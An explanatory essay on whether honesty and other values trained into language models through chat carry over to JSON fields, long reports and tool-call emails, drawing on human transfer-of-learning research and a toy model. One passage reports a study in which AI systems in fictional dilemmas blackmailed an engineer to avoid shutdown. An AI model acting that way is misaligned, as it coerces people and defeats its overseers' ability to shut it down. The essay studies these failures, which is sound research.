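# Why value training may fail to transfer across output formats and lengths

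## Value training, output formats and what counts as transfer

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a vast body of existing text (pretraining), then train it further to make it more capable and better behaved. Value training is training meant to make the model act on a value, such as honesty or care for the people it deals with. Most value training has used short chat replies, but the same models now also write long reports, fill in data fields, send emails and carry out agentic tasks, which take several steps and involve calling software tools. It isn't obvious that values trained through chat replies will also guide the model in this other work. Psychologists have studied a version of this problem in people for more than a century, under the name transfer of learning.

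### How value training works

Demonstration training (supervised fine-tuning) starts from example responses that show the wanted behaviour. Training adjusts the model's weights so that each example response becomes more probable, token by token, given its prompt. To train a model to admit uncertainty, a developer would collect questions with doubtful answers, pair each with a reply that admits the doubt, and train on a few thousand pairs. Another model often writes the examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes one set of about 10,000 transcripts, from which a judge model had removed every case where the assistant misbehaved.

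Preference training uses comparisons between replies, so it needs no ideal response to copy. A rater picks the better of two replies to the same prompt, and the developers use many such choices to fit a preference model, which gives any reply a score *r*. The usual formula puts the probability that reply A beats reply B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean even odds and a two-point lead gives A about an 88% chance. The developers then train the language model towards replies that score high. However, when Kutasov and colleagues used their preference model to select good examples of an AI acting in ethical dilemmas, the result was worse than with the simple judge. They suspect that the preference model was poor at identifying good conduct in that setting.

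In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer can be a program that checks whether code runs, a second model with a list of rules, or a preference model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RL suits agentic work better than demonstrations do because the score can arrive at the end of a long task.

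Document training uses synthetic articles, essays or stories about the values instead of conversations. The model trains on them as it did on ordinary text during pretraining. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that behave in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. They then added a stage of general chat examples to get the model used to conversation.

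Value training has used so much chat data mainly because chat was the product. Kutasov and colleagues report that when Anthropic trained Claude 4, its main model family in 2025, nearly all the RL environments for harmlessness were conversations with a user and no tool calls, and that this kind of data had been enough while people mostly used the models for chatting. Chat data is probably also easier to produce and rate. A rater can compare two paragraphs in a minute, whereas two twenty-page reports might take most of a day, and an agentic task needs a working mock-up of a mailbox or a database before the model can attempt it. Fine-tuning, preference tuning and RL don't require chat, and Lambert, in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, treats tool use as one more skill that all three can train. Anthropic has since added tool definitions to some of its harmlessness environments.

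### One value in four output formats

A value behaviour is something a model does in a given case that expresses a value, such as admitting that it is unsure. A value disposition is a tendency to show that behaviour wherever the value applies, whatever the output format. Testers observe only behaviours and must infer the disposition from them, which they can do only weakly if all their cases look alike. Kutasov and colleagues encountered this problem with fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on similar dilemmas lowered the rate of misconduct on that test, but not on a broader audit that the training data did not resemble.

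Honesty about a single uncertain fact can illustrate what a disposition would have to cover. Suppose a small museum asks a model when the town's paper mill closed, and the model's best guess is 1974, with perhaps an even chance of being right.

In a chat reply, the model can easily give the honest answer, which is "probably 1974, but the museum should check." Chat is the training format, and the model has seen thousands of replies structured this way.

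The museum's catalogue software wants the same fact as a **JSON field**. JSON is a plain-text format for data, built from named fields, and here the field for the closing year takes a four-digit number and has no room for a caveat. The sentence that carried the doubt in chat has nowhere to go. If the software accepts an empty value, an empty value is the honest entry. Otherwise the model can decline to complete the record, or it can enter 1974, and then a coin-flip sits in the catalogue looking exactly like a fact. (A tester has to be fair about this. If the set-up allows neither an empty value nor a refusal, a bare 1974 is no evidence about the model's honesty.)

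Next the museum orders a twenty-page report on local industry. It has plenty of room for caveats, but the mill's closing is one of perhaps two hundred dates, most of which the model knows well. The model has to hedge this date both in the body and in the summary on page one, without hedging dates that don't need it. A warning in the introduction that some dates are approximate would hardly help, since the reader couldn't tell which.

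The last format is an **email sent by a tool call**. The museum has asked the model to order a commemorative plaque, and the model can call a function that takes a recipient, a subject and a body and sends the message. The body is ordinary prose, so the writing is close to chat. But the reader is a sign-maker who never asked the question and will engrave the year in brass, and there may be nobody checking the text before it is sent. The honest thing may well be to hold the email and ask the museum first.

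So the same value can require the model to write a sentence, leave a field empty, hedge in the right place or not send an email, depending on the output format. A model could learn to write the sentence without learning the other behaviours.

### Near and far transfer

The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000), a chapter on how people learn, defines transfer as the ability to extend what one has learned in one context to new contexts. Transfer is near when the new task is closely similar and far when it differs in many respects, with no sharp boundary between the two. Pan and Rickard (2018), in *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning*, note that there is no absolute line between transfer and ordinary learning either. For their review, they decided that a delay or a change of room alone was too small a difference to count as transfer.

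Deciding what "similar" means is harder. The article *Cognitive Training* defines it by subject, so transfer from algebra to geometry is near and transfer from algebra to Chinese is far. By that definition, all four museum cases are near transfer because the subject never changes. If we judge similarity by the form of the answer instead, transfer from chat to the JSON field is far.

In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) argued that a century of debate over whether far transfer happens at all had been inconclusive because researchers were comparing studies that differed along different dimensions. They proposed a taxonomy of nine dimensions and noted that a case can be near or far on each.

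Three dimensions describe the content, meaning what carries over:

- **Learned skill:** anything from a fixed procedure to a general principle.
- **Performance change:** what the tester measures, for instance speed, accuracy or the quality of the approach.
- **Memory demands:** whether the learner only has to carry out something that the tester has pointed to, or has to notice unprompted that old learning applies and then recall it.

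*Brief Strategy Training in Aging* summarizes a proposal that transfer is most likely when a deep, general principle is applied to a specific task, when the trained and new tasks have similar requirements, and when the new task requires little memory.

The other six describe the context: knowledge domain, physical context, temporal context (how much time has passed), functional context (what the activity is for), social context, and modality (the form in which the learner takes in the material or responds). *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, rates one example on all six. A student learns genetics in an introductory course and then, over the winter break, talks with a relative about the chance that the relative's baby will have brown eyes. The knowledge domain and social context are near, and so is the temporal context, since the student took the course that same semester. The physical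 context is far because the conversation happens away from the classroom, the functional context is far because the purpose is family life rather than coursework, and the modality is far because the student is talking rather than writing an exam.

The ratings below repeat the same exercise for the four museum cases. They are judgement calls, and "social context" is used a little more broadly than usual, to include who receives the output.

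| Dimension | Chat reply | JSON field | Twenty-page report | Email by tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance change | A sentence of doubt | An empty value or a refusal | A hedge at the right date | A hedge in the body, or no email yet |
| Memory demands | Low: the question is about this one fact | Higher: the task looks like form-filling | High: one doubtful date among two hundred | High: the task looks like an errand |
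| Functional context | Near: informing a person | Far: feeding a program | Middling: a document to keep | Far: an act with consequences |
| Social context | Near: the person who asked | Far: perhaps no reader at all | Middling: readers unknown | Far: a third party |
| Modality | Near | Far: four digits | Middling: prose, but a lot of it | Fairly near: short prose inside a tool call |

Two more dimensions, knowledge domain and learned skill, apply to a model but do not separate the columns. The example deliberately holds the knowledge domain fixed. Real tests often can't, because data fields tend to come with data-entry work and tool calls with office or coding work, so a drop in honesty could come from either the subject or the format. Learned skill does not separate the columns because all four cases share the same training. The dispute is over whether that training taught the model a procedure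 (add a sentence of doubt) or a principle (never convey more confidence than the evidence supports).

Physical and temporal context don't apply to a model. It has no physical surroundings, and its weights normally stay fixed after training, so it doesn't forget as time passes. Further training that overwrites earlier training may well matter, as may the distance between page one and page fourteen of a report, but neither is the passage of time in Barnett and Ceci's sense.

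The table also shows why "the model is less honest in emails" would be a puzzling result. The email's text is similar to a chat reply, but sending it is a very different act. A tester could separate the effect of the writing format from the effect of sending by having the model draft the same email and leaving the museum to send it.

In people, a change of format is usually a small step. *Far transfer of retrieval-practice benefits* gives a change in test format as its example of near transfer. Pan and Rickard pooled 122 experiments, with more than 10,000 participants, on whether practice tests help people in new contexts. The average benefit over restudying the material was 0.40 standard deviations, and transfer between test formats was among the strongest kinds. This offers only limited encouragement for language models, because transfer depended heavily on whether the final test called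 for the same response as the practice. After correction for publication bias, the analysis often predicted no benefit when neither that condition nor the other favourable ones held. A student who recalls a fact in practice and later picks it from a list is giving the same answer twice, whereas a model that learned to write "I'm not sure" has to give a different response when it should leave a field empty.

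### The transfer ratio

A simple measure makes it possible to compare formats. The transfer ratio is the gain in a new format divided by the gain in the training format:

transfer ratio = (score after − score before, new format) ÷ (score after − score before, training format)

Here is an example with invented numbers. Before value training, a model admits uncertainty in 20% of the cases where it should, in both chat and reports. After training, it does so in 90% of the chat cases and 55% of the report cases. The gain is 70 percentage points in chat and 35 in reports, so the ratio is 35/70 = 0.5, which means half of the improvement carried over to reports. A ratio of 1 would mean all of it did, and a ratio of 0 would mean none did.

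Scores after training can mislead on their own, because formats may start from different baselines. Suppose, continuing the invented example, that the same model already scored 60% on data fields that accept an empty value, perhaps because its pretraining text was full of tables with blank cells, and that training raised this to 75%. Data fields would then look safer than reports, which scored 55%, even though training added only 15 points to the data-field score, a ratio of about 0.21, and most of the honesty was present beforehand. Researchers in Pan and Rickard's field account for baselines by measuring every effect against a control group. For a model, the natural control is the same model before value training or, better, a copy that received an equal amount of training on neutral chat.

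High baselines also distort the ratio. A format that starts at 85% can gain at most 15 points, so its ratio can't exceed 0.21. It's safer to publish the before and after scores alongside the ratio. Barnett and Ceci thought a single effect size for far transfer was misguided because the cases differ on too many dimensions, and averaging the ratios for several formats would be a mistake for the same reason.

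The denominator of the transfer ratio, the gain in the trained format, needs as much care as the numerator. Early studies of children who learned LOGO, a programming language for schools, often found no improvement in their problem-solving elsewhere. According to the National Research Council, many of those studies had not checked whether the children had learned LOGO, and when researchers did check, they often found that the children had not learned enough. One later project taught debugging thoroughly and told the students where else it would be useful; their share of correct instructions on a different task rose from 33% to 55%. In *The Role of Initial Learning, Problem Features, Prior Knowledge, and Pattern Recognition*, Dinsmore, Baggetta and colleagues (2014) found that nearly 11% of their 178 participants could not solve the original problem right after studying it, and left those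 people out of the transfer analysis. With models, too, transfer is hard to measure when the initial gain is small. If chat honesty rose only from 20% to 24%, two points of noise in the report score would change the ratio by 0.5.

The ratio can also fall below zero, when training makes the new format worse. People readily show this kind of negative transfer. The National Research Council describes a water-jar experiment in which adults practised on five problems that could all be solved with one roundabout formula. On later problems with a much shorter solution, 74% of them still used the formula, while none of the adults who had skipped the practice did. A model might likewise carry its habit of hedging in chat into the museum's catalogue and write "probably 1974" in a field that takes only digits, which makes the record invalid. Or it might hedge on every date in the report, including those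 it knows, and still score 100% on a test that includes only doubtful dates. Dinsmore and colleagues argue that to show successful transfer, a learner must also show when *not* to apply the lesson. By that standard, a test of honesty about uncertainty must include questions the model can answer.

If a tester has taken care of all this and the ratio for reports is still 0.5, training may have built separate habits, each tied to features of the training cases. Following the idea behind identical elements theory, each habit would weaken as the new case shares fewer of those features. Another possibility is that the model did learn the value but the report lacks the cues that would call it up, as psychologists' work on encoding specificity would suggest. Or the examples may have taught only what the principle looks like in chat, and not the principle itself. In that case, teaching the model reasons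 and character might carry over where more examples would not.

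## The view that training builds separate habits tied to shared features

If training builds separate habits, then the museum's model learned something narrower than honesty from chat training. It learned to add a sentence of doubt when a person asks a question in a chat and the answer is shaky.

This view applies identical elements theory to language models. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) gathered evidence for the theory and argued that practice on one task helps with another only through elements the two tasks share. Many teachers at the time thought that hard subjects such as Latin and geometry strengthened the mind for every other purpose, as if it were a muscle.

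### Judging rectangles and lines

The experiments followed one plan. A person made a set of judgements, practised on a neighbouring set while learning the right answer after each guess, and then repeated the first set. In one experiment, four people practised judging the areas of rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres. Before and after, they also judged triangles, larger rectangles, and a mixture of circles, trapezoids and other shapes. As a group they improved less on these than on the practice rectangles, and in general the gain shrank as the sizes moved further from the practice range. (Shapes of 240 square centimetres and over broke the pattern, and Thorndike and Woodworth doubted that chance could explain it.)

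The results were starker for line length, where practice on short lines didn't help two subjects judge longer ones. The first, W., practised on 37 cards, each with a line of 0.5 to 1.5 inches. W.'s total error fell from 9 eighths of an inch on the first run through the cards to 2 eighths on the fortieth. W. also judged 28 lines of 6 to 12 inches before and after this practice, and there the total error rose from 7.5 inches to 11 inches, or from about 0.27 to 0.39 inches per line. The second subject, T., cut the total error on short lines from 8 eighths of an inch to 2 eighths but stayed at 7.5 inches on the long ones. Practice on short lines didn't help W. judge the length of an envelope, a brush or a wrench either.

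Not everyone's results looked like this. C. practised on lines of 6 to 12 inches, and her total error on 13 test lines of 15 to 24 inches fell from 31 inches to 9. All her early errors on the test were underestimates, so she may have learned to guess higher, a correction that works on long lines as well as short ones. In another task, W. and T. both practised on rectangles and triangles for more than a month and cut their error on those shapes to well under half. On irregular shapes, T.'s total error fell to 31% of its earlier level, while W.'s stayed at 98%.

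Thorndike and Woodworth based their case against a general power of discrimination on this unevenness. Everyone's training followed the same plan, so a general effect should have appeared widely and fairly evenly, and it didn't. The small samples weaken this argument. No experiment had more than six subjects and several had only two or three, so chance alone would have made the results uneven, and W.'s rise from 7.5 to 11 inches may be partly noise. Thorndike and Woodworth wrote that they were looking for general tendencies and not exact amounts. The safer conclusion is that large gains on one task often came with little or no gain on a closely related one.

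The theory allows for more than narrow habits, because a shared element can also be an idea. N. had to judge areas in square centimetres, knowing little more than that an inch is 2.54 centimetres. On four of the smaller test shapes, her average error was 22.7 square centimetres. After she looked for two minutes at sample areas of 1, 10, 50 and 100 square centimetres, the error dropped to 8.8. Twenty-eight rounds of practice on rectangles then reduced it only slightly more, to 6.0. Knowing what a square centimetre looks like helps with every shape. If value training gave a model an equally usable idea, such as never conveying more confidence than the evidence supports, identical elements theory would predict wide transfer.

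### Shared elements as rules

The 1901 theory's weak point is that it gives no way to list the shared elements in advance. *Transfer*, a National Academies chapter on job training (not the biology teachers' review of the same name), warns of circular reasoning, in which a researcher sees transfer, infers that the tasks must share elements, and then cites those elements as the explanation. The same could easily happen with language models. Someone who sees honesty carry over to emails but not to data fields can always explain it afterwards by saying that emails are more like chat.

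Singley and Anderson's 1989 restatement dealt with this by making the element a production rule, which has a condition and an action. The action follows when everything in the condition matches what the person currently has in mind. For the museum's model, a rule might be that if a person has asked a question in chat and the answer is uncertain, then the model writes a sentence expressing doubt. Singley and Anderson wrote 107 rules that could together simulate a person using three text editors. Some rules applied to all three editors, some to two and some to only one. Counting the overlap gave a testable prediction of how much learning people would save when they moved to a second editor.

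In *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* (2013), Taatgen went back to the editor data and compared the theory's predictions with people's performance. For transfer between the line editors, which work on text a line at a time, and the screen editor, the theory predicted 33% based on shared rules, about half the 62% that people showed. Taatgen proposes breaking each rule into much smaller steps, such as moving or comparing a single piece of information. Many of these steps occur in quite different tasks, so the theory then predicts more transfer.

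Whether value training transfers depends largely on the size of the pieces that a model learns. If it learns the whole museum rule as one piece, the rule is useless outside chat. If it learns to notice thin evidence as one piece and to write a sentence of doubt as another, the first piece can work in all four formats, and only the second needs replacing. The theory does not determine which of these a neural network will learn.

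Programming students show partial transfer between languages. Anderson (1995), in *Transfer of Skills Among Programming Languages*, reported on students who learned one of LISP, Prolog and Pascal and then another. Knowing the first language gave them little or no advantage in time or errors when they wrote code in the second. But they read the instructions for the second language faster, specifically the passages about concepts the two languages shared. Similarly, when people who already knew both languages solved the same problem in each, they spent less time planning the second program but no less time coding it. They also tended to reuse the method from the first program, even where another would have suited the second language better.

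Anderson explains this by distinguishing procedural from declarative knowledge. Procedural knowledge, the rules that drive skilled action, produces high performance but transfers poorly. Declarative knowledge, meaning facts and concepts, transfers well but produces slower, clumsier performance. If something similar holds for language models, a model might explain honesty well in any format but be reliably honest only in chat.

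Transfer can also fail when the subject stays the same but the kind of response changes. *Transfer*, the job-training chapter, describes two studies in which people who practised evaluating LISP functions got better at evaluating other functions but not at writing them, while those who practised writing functions got better at writing but not at evaluating. Switching between evaluating and writing is close to a change of output format. A model that has learned to pick the more honest of two replies may be no better at writing an honest reply itself.

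However, the chapter also describes nearly perfect transfer across a complete change of output. English-German bilinguals repeated one sentence twelve times, as fast as they could, and then said it in their other language. They were just as fast on the translation as on the twelfth repetition. MacKay, who ran the experiment, argued that the speakers only needed to practice the meaning, which both languages share, because they had already mastered the sounds and muscle movements of each language. Similarly, language models have usually had plenty of practice at writing JSON and reports before value training begins, so the format itself shouldn't be an obstacle if the model learns the value at the level of meaning.

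Logan and Klapp found the opposite when they had people do arithmetic with letters, checking for instance whether A + 2 = D. At first people counted through the alphabet, and each extra step added 486 milliseconds. After twelve sessions of nearly 500 problems each, a step added only 45 milliseconds. When the experimenters then changed the ten letters, the time per step rose almost to its original level. According to Logan's theory, people had stopped counting and were recalling stored answers. Long practice on a narrow set of problems had made them fast at those problems without making them much better at the general task. A model trained for a long time on very similar chats could likewise improve in those chats without improving much in general.

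### Whether evidence about abilities applies to values

The largest body of data on how transfer weakens as tasks become less similar comes from programmes that claim to improve general mental ability. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala combined 14 meta-analyses, with 332 samples and 21,968 participants, of programmes such as working-memory exercises, video games, music lessons and chess. They found near transfer even after controlling for placebo effects, so people who practise one memory task do get better at similar ones. Far transfer, for example from a memory exercise to an intelligence test, averaged 0.12 standard deviations before any corrections. It fell to 0.00 when they corrected for publication bias and kept only studies whose control group did some other activity. The corrected averages for the separate programmes ranged from −0.03 to 0.02, so no type of programme produced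 meaningful far transfer on average.

Au and colleagues dispute the part about control groups, having found no meaningful difference between active and passive controls. Gobet and Sala reply that this analysis mixed near with far transfer and pooled meta-analyses that had some studies in common.

These results fit identical elements theory well, but they don't imply that honesty will fail to carry over from chat to reports, since that would be near transfer by Gobet and Sala's definition. The theory predicts a partial loss that depends on how much the two formats share.

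A more basic objection is that judging lengths, remembering digits and writing LISP are abilities, and a value is not. A person who can't judge a ten-inch line has to learn a skill, whereas the museum's model can almost certainly write a hedge on page fourteen of a report if asked. Value training changes what a model tends to do with skills it already has. The zero for far transfer measures whether practice makes people better at unrelated tasks, so it would be wrong to use it to predict whether values transfer.

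Still, a tendency needs a trigger just as a skill does, and identical elements theory is about what a response gets attached to. Thorndike and Woodworth's list of mental functions ran from spelling and multiplication to chess and morality, though they tested only the measurable ones. *Defects In The Rival Accounts Continued*, an old book chapter on mental training, discusses neatness in schoolchildren, which is closer to a value. It accepts that neatness in one classroom may stay within narrow limits. But if the teacher urges neatness in arithmetic as something of universal value, it claims, the geography papers will be neater too, even if nobody mentions geography. Taken at face value, the example shows that a value-like habit can stay limited to one setting by default, and that a teacher can extend it to others with fairly little effort.

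The nearest parallel in language models so far is the work of Kutasov and colleagues, in which the benefit of training on fictional dilemmas did not carry over to the broader audit. Separate habits would produce that result, but the result doesn't rule out the other explanations.

### A toy model

A small model makes the theory exact. It is only an illustration, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

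Let the model's tendency to hedge depend on two features: whether the value is at stake (here, whether the answer is uncertain) and whether the format is one that it met in training. The features add up to a score called a logit:

logit = −2 + value weight (if the value is at stake) + format weight (if the format is a training format)

The probability of hedging is 1/(1 + e^−logit). Before training, both weights are zero, so the logit is −2 and the model hedges 12% of the time. Training has to raise the logit to +4, where the model hedges 98% of the time, whenever the value is at stake in a training format. The two weights must therefore add up to 6.

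Many pairs of weights would work. We assume that training finds the pair with the smallest sum of squares, a common simplification of how gradual training behaves. With one training format, that pair is an even split, since 3² + 3² = 18 while 6² + 0² = 36. Half of the learning therefore goes to honesty and half to chat. In a format the model has never trained on, the chat half is missing, so the logit is −2 + 3 = +1 and the model hedges 73% of the time.

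Now suppose there are *k* training formats, each with its own weight, and they all share the value weight *v*. Training minimises v² + k(6 − v)², which has its minimum at v = 6k/(k + 1).

| Training formats | Value weight | Weight on each format | Hedging in an unseen format | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 73% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 88% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 95% | 0.97 |

Hedging in the training formats is 98% in every row, so a tester who looked only there would see no difference between the three models. Additional formats help because a format weight is useful in one format only, while the value weight is useful in all of them. (Experiments on training data built on varied formats come later.)

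The toy model also predicts faulty behavior in the training format itself. When the model trained on one format gets a chat question that it can reliably answer, the value feature is absent but the chat feature is present. The logit is therefore again +1, and the model hedges on 73% of such questions. If a real model's honesty is partly a chat habit, it should hedge too much in chat as well as too little elsewhere.

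That suggests adding contrast examples, which are chats where the value is not at stake and the right reply is a plain answer. If training must keep the logit at −2 in these chats, the format weight must be zero and the value weight must be the full 6. Hedging in an unseen format then rises to 98%, even though the model has trained only on chat.

Any failure that remains in a new format must now come from a weak value feature, meaning that the model does not recognise that the value is at stake. If a JSON field makes the uncertainty half as noticeable, the feature counts for 0.5 instead of 1, the logit is −2 + 3 = +1, and the model again hedges 73% of the time. A chat habit and weak recognition can therefore give identical scores in the new format. They differ in how often the model hedges needlessly in chat, which is 73% of the time with the habit and 12% without it.

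Contrast examples work less well against Singley and Anderson's kind of rule. A production rule applies only when its whole condition matches, whereas the toy model adds up its features one at a time. A third feature, present only when the value is at stake *and* the format is chat, can imitate such a rule. Contrast examples do not constrain this feature's weight, because the feature is absent from all of them. The smallest weights now split the 6 evenly between the value and the combination, and hedging in an unseen format is back at 73%, with no needless hedging in chat to reveal the problem. More training formats would still help. If each has its own combination feature and its own contrast examples, the value weight is again 6k/(k + 1). Contrast examples can therefore remove a plain chat habit, but weakening a rule whose condition includes chat requires training in more formats.

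### The Deep Value Benchmark

The toy model assumes that a value and a surface feature share the weight equally when the training data doesn't distinguish them. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested what language models do when a value and a surface feature always occur together. A model reads a series of one user's choices between two AI agents. In every choice the user prefers, say, an agent that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The model then sees a new pair with the styles swapped, an informal agent that avoids harm and a formal one that is fair, and predicts which the user would choose. The model has generalised by value if it picks the first and by style if it picks the second.

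The benchmark uses eleven values, among them justice, fidelity and tradition, and twenty surface features that human raters judged to be shallow and fairly neutral. The choices come from eight areas of work, such as healthcare and law. Across nine models and about 105,000 answers, the models chose according to the value 30% of the time, and every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. More examples did not raise the rate, which was 31%, 30% and 30% as the number of examples rose to 40. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. The rate varied more by value, reaching 51% for tradition and 42% for universalism.

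An even split of the weight would have given 50%, so a rate of 30% means the surface feature leads by about 0.85 on the logit scale. As an illustration, putting that lead into the toy model with one training format lowers hedging in an unseen format from 73% to 64%. Surface features might have an advantage because formal language is visible in every sentence, while a commitment to avoiding harm has to be inferred.

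The benchmark's models learned only from examples in the prompt, and their weights never changed. The 30% therefore measures what finished models tend to pick up from a user's choices, not what value training would have put into the weights. Fine-tuning uses far more examples, and they rarely tie a value to one surface feature as strictly as the benchmark does. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe this perfect pairing of value and feature as a worst case and leave task-specific training to future work. The models were also predicting someone else's preferences, which is a different task from acting on their own values. They date from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0.

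The models' choices could also be defended, since the examples fit both readings equally well and some users do care more about tone than about justice. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. But when they told the models outright to generalise by the underlying value, the rate rose only to 33%. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because the reasoning kept bringing up the surface features. The models did much better in a separate check that named the values behind the options and asked them to match the values to the options. They could apply a value once it was named, but had trouble working out from the examples which value was involved.

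## The view that the value is learned but the new format does not call it up

The models in the Deep Value Benchmark handled values much better once someone had named the value for them. People often need the same kind of prompting to use what they know. So value training may have worked even when the value fails to appear in a new format. The museum's model may have learned never to convey more confidence than it has, and still enter 1974 without qualification in the catalogue because the four-digit field provides no cue, a feature of the situation that calls up something already learned. In chat, a person asking a question may be that cue.

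### Cues in memory experiments

Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson stated the idea for human memory in 1973 and called it the encoding specificity principle. A cue helps people remember something only if it matches how they took that thing in at the time, however closely the cue and the thing remembered are linked in general.

Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, had already tested this with lists of 24 words. Each word had a strong cue, which makes many people think of it, and a weak cue, which hardly ever does. For BLACK, the strong cue was *white* and the weak cue was *train*. In the first experiment, students who studied the words alone recalled 14.1 without cues and 19.0 with the strong cues. Other students, who studied each word beside its weak cue, recalled 10.7 without cues, 15.7 with the same weak cues, and 13.9 with strong cues they hadn't seen before.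 On a strict reading of the principle, those new strong cues should not have raised recall above 10.7.

Thomson and Tulving suspected that some students had ignored the weak cues while studying and had taken in BLACK in the ordinary way. In a second experiment they therefore began with two lists on which the weak cues appeared both at study and at test, so that students would learn to rely on them. Recall on those lists averaged 18.3 words. When a later test switched to strong cues without warning, recall fell to about 5.5 words, which was no better than the 7.1 that students managed with no cues at all. *White* was useless to people who had stored BLACK as something to do with trains. (The sudden switch may simply have confused them. Thomson and Tulving raised this objection themselves and ran a third experiment to deal with it, which they counted as further support.)

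Recognising a word is normally easier than recalling it, but Tulving and Thomson found that they could reverse this, an effect called recognition failure of recallable words. Muter (1984), in *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning*, describes the usual procedure. People study pairs such as *glue–chair*. They then see *chair* by itself and say whether it was on the list, and finally they see *glue* and try to recall its partner. Some people fail to recognise *chair* but then produce it when they see *glue*. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, 16 psychology students learned 48 pairs and sometimes failed to recognise words that they could reproduce, even with no time limit on the recognition test, so lack of time doesn't explain the effect.

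Tulving and Wiseman pooled 40 conditions from 12 experiments and found that the size of the failure follows a simple curve:

P(recognised, given recalled) = P(recognised) + 0.5 × [P(recognised) − P(recognised)²]

If people recognise half the words overall, this gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, so they fail to recognise about three in eight of the words they can recall.

Muter found an exception to the curve. Twenty-four students marked the famous surnames on a list, then filled in the same surnames from first names and short descriptions. Of the surnames they could recall, they had failed to recognise 35% of the common ones, such as Cooper, but only 1.4% of the unique ones, such as Kierkegaard. The curve would have given about 40% for the unique surnames. Muter suggests that "Cooper" can bring to mind many people besides the novelist, whereas most students know of one Kierkegaard at most.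 Recognition failure therefore seems to require something that people can interpret in more than one way. The mill's closing date is more like Cooper, because it can be a claim made to a person who will rely on it or the contents of a box.

Later researchers have disputed how far the principle goes. In experiments in 1975, Leo Postman found that strong cues did help people who had studied with weak ones. James Nairne argues that a match between study and test helps only when the cue also distinguishes the memory from others. If he is right, a line found in nearly every prompt, such as one telling the model to be a helpful assistant, would be a poor cue for honesty however often it had appeared during value training.

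Morris, Bransford and Franks (1977) applied similar reasoning to how people think about the material they learn. Memory researchers had mostly held that people remember a word better after thinking about its meaning than after thinking about its sound. Morris and colleagues had people answer questions about either the meaning or the rhyme of each word. The questions about meaning led to better memory on an ordinary recognition test, but the questions about rhyme led to better memory on a test that depended on rhyme. They called this transfer-appropriate processing, which means that practice helps most when the later task requires the same mental work.

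For a model, transfer would then depend on how similar the work is, not on how similar the outputs look. Writing a chat reply that contains only a year may have more in common with filling a JSON field than with writing a careful paragraph. However, transfer-appropriate processing invites the same circular reasoning as identical elements theory, because nobody has precisely defined what makes the work in two tasks match.

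### The divers

The best-known evidence that context affects recall comes from Godden and Baddeley (1975). Sixteen divers heard lists of words on land or underwater and tried to recall them four minutes later, in the same place or the other one. Every diver did all four combinations. They recalled far more words when the two places matched (F = 22.0, where chance alone tends to produce values near 1). Murre (2021), in *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory*, converts this to a difference of at least 2.7 standard deviations, well above the 0.8 that psychologists usually call large.

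Murre could find no published replication, so he ran one, again with 16 divers and almost the same procedure. The effect did not appear (F = 2.0, p = 0.16). Divers recalled words learned on land equally well in both places. They recalled words learned underwater better on land, the opposite of what the original study would suggest.

In an *Addendum* to the paper, Murre (2022) accepted that the analysis behind that p-value should have accounted for each diver having done all four conditions, and for the order of those conditions. The corrected analysis gives p = 0.017 for the interaction between the place of learning and the place of recall. Although this interaction is significant, Murre still counts the replication as a failure because the pattern of the averages was unlike the original.

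Godden and Baddeley's divers worked about seven metres down in cold open water near Oban over four days, while Murre's sat in a heated indoor pool 1.8 metres deep and finished in about an hour and a half, filmed by a television crew. The shallow pool may have differed too little from the poolside, and the divers may have confused four lists learned in quick succession. These differences could explain a smaller effect, but an effect that disappears in a swimming pool is a weak basis for expecting large effects from every change of setting.

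Murre doesn't conclude that context is irrelevant. He cites a 2001 meta-analysis by Smith and Vela, in which the effect of surroundings on free recall is often only about 0.25 standard deviations. At that size, a person tested in the matching place would outscore a person tested elsewhere about 57% of the time, and a study of 16 people would usually miss the effect.

In *Context-dependent memory effects in two immersive virtual reality environments*, Shin, Masís-Obando and colleagues (2020) looked for conditions that make the effect stronger. They put 64 people in a virtual ocean or on a virtual Mars, where each person found 48 items and judged whether each would be useful for surviving there. In a surprise test, people recalled 32% of the items if they were in the same world and 26% if they were in the other one. The benefit was significant only for items they had judged useful in the world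 where they found them. Shin and colleagues think that a memory depends on its context when the person has linked the two, and that earlier experiments often failed to find the effect because they changed only a background colour or a room. Because they combined many features to get a strong effect, they can't tell which ones were necessary.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the textbook story. Specific cues that people used while learning can matter a great deal, while their surroundings usually matter a little. If models behaved similarly, asking for a chat answer in JSON might do little harm, because a person is still asking a question. A data-entry job with no questioner might do much more harm, even if the model had to write the same four digits. However, none of these experiments measured a value, and their effect sizes can't be applied to models.

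### Behaviour as a mixture of policies

For language models the idea has a convenient mathematical form. A policy is a consistent way of responding to prompts. Suppose that a model contains several policies and that each prompt makes some of them more likely to take charge:

P(y|x) = Σₖ gₖ(x) Pₖ(y|x)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response, and Pₖ(y|x) is the probability that policy *k* would give that response. The selector gₖ(x) is the weight on policy *k* for that prompt, and the weights add up to 1. Value training could improve the policies, or it could leave them unchanged and change which one the selector weights most. If it mostly changes the selector, and mostly for chat prompts, the value will be present in the model but will not show up in the reports it writes.

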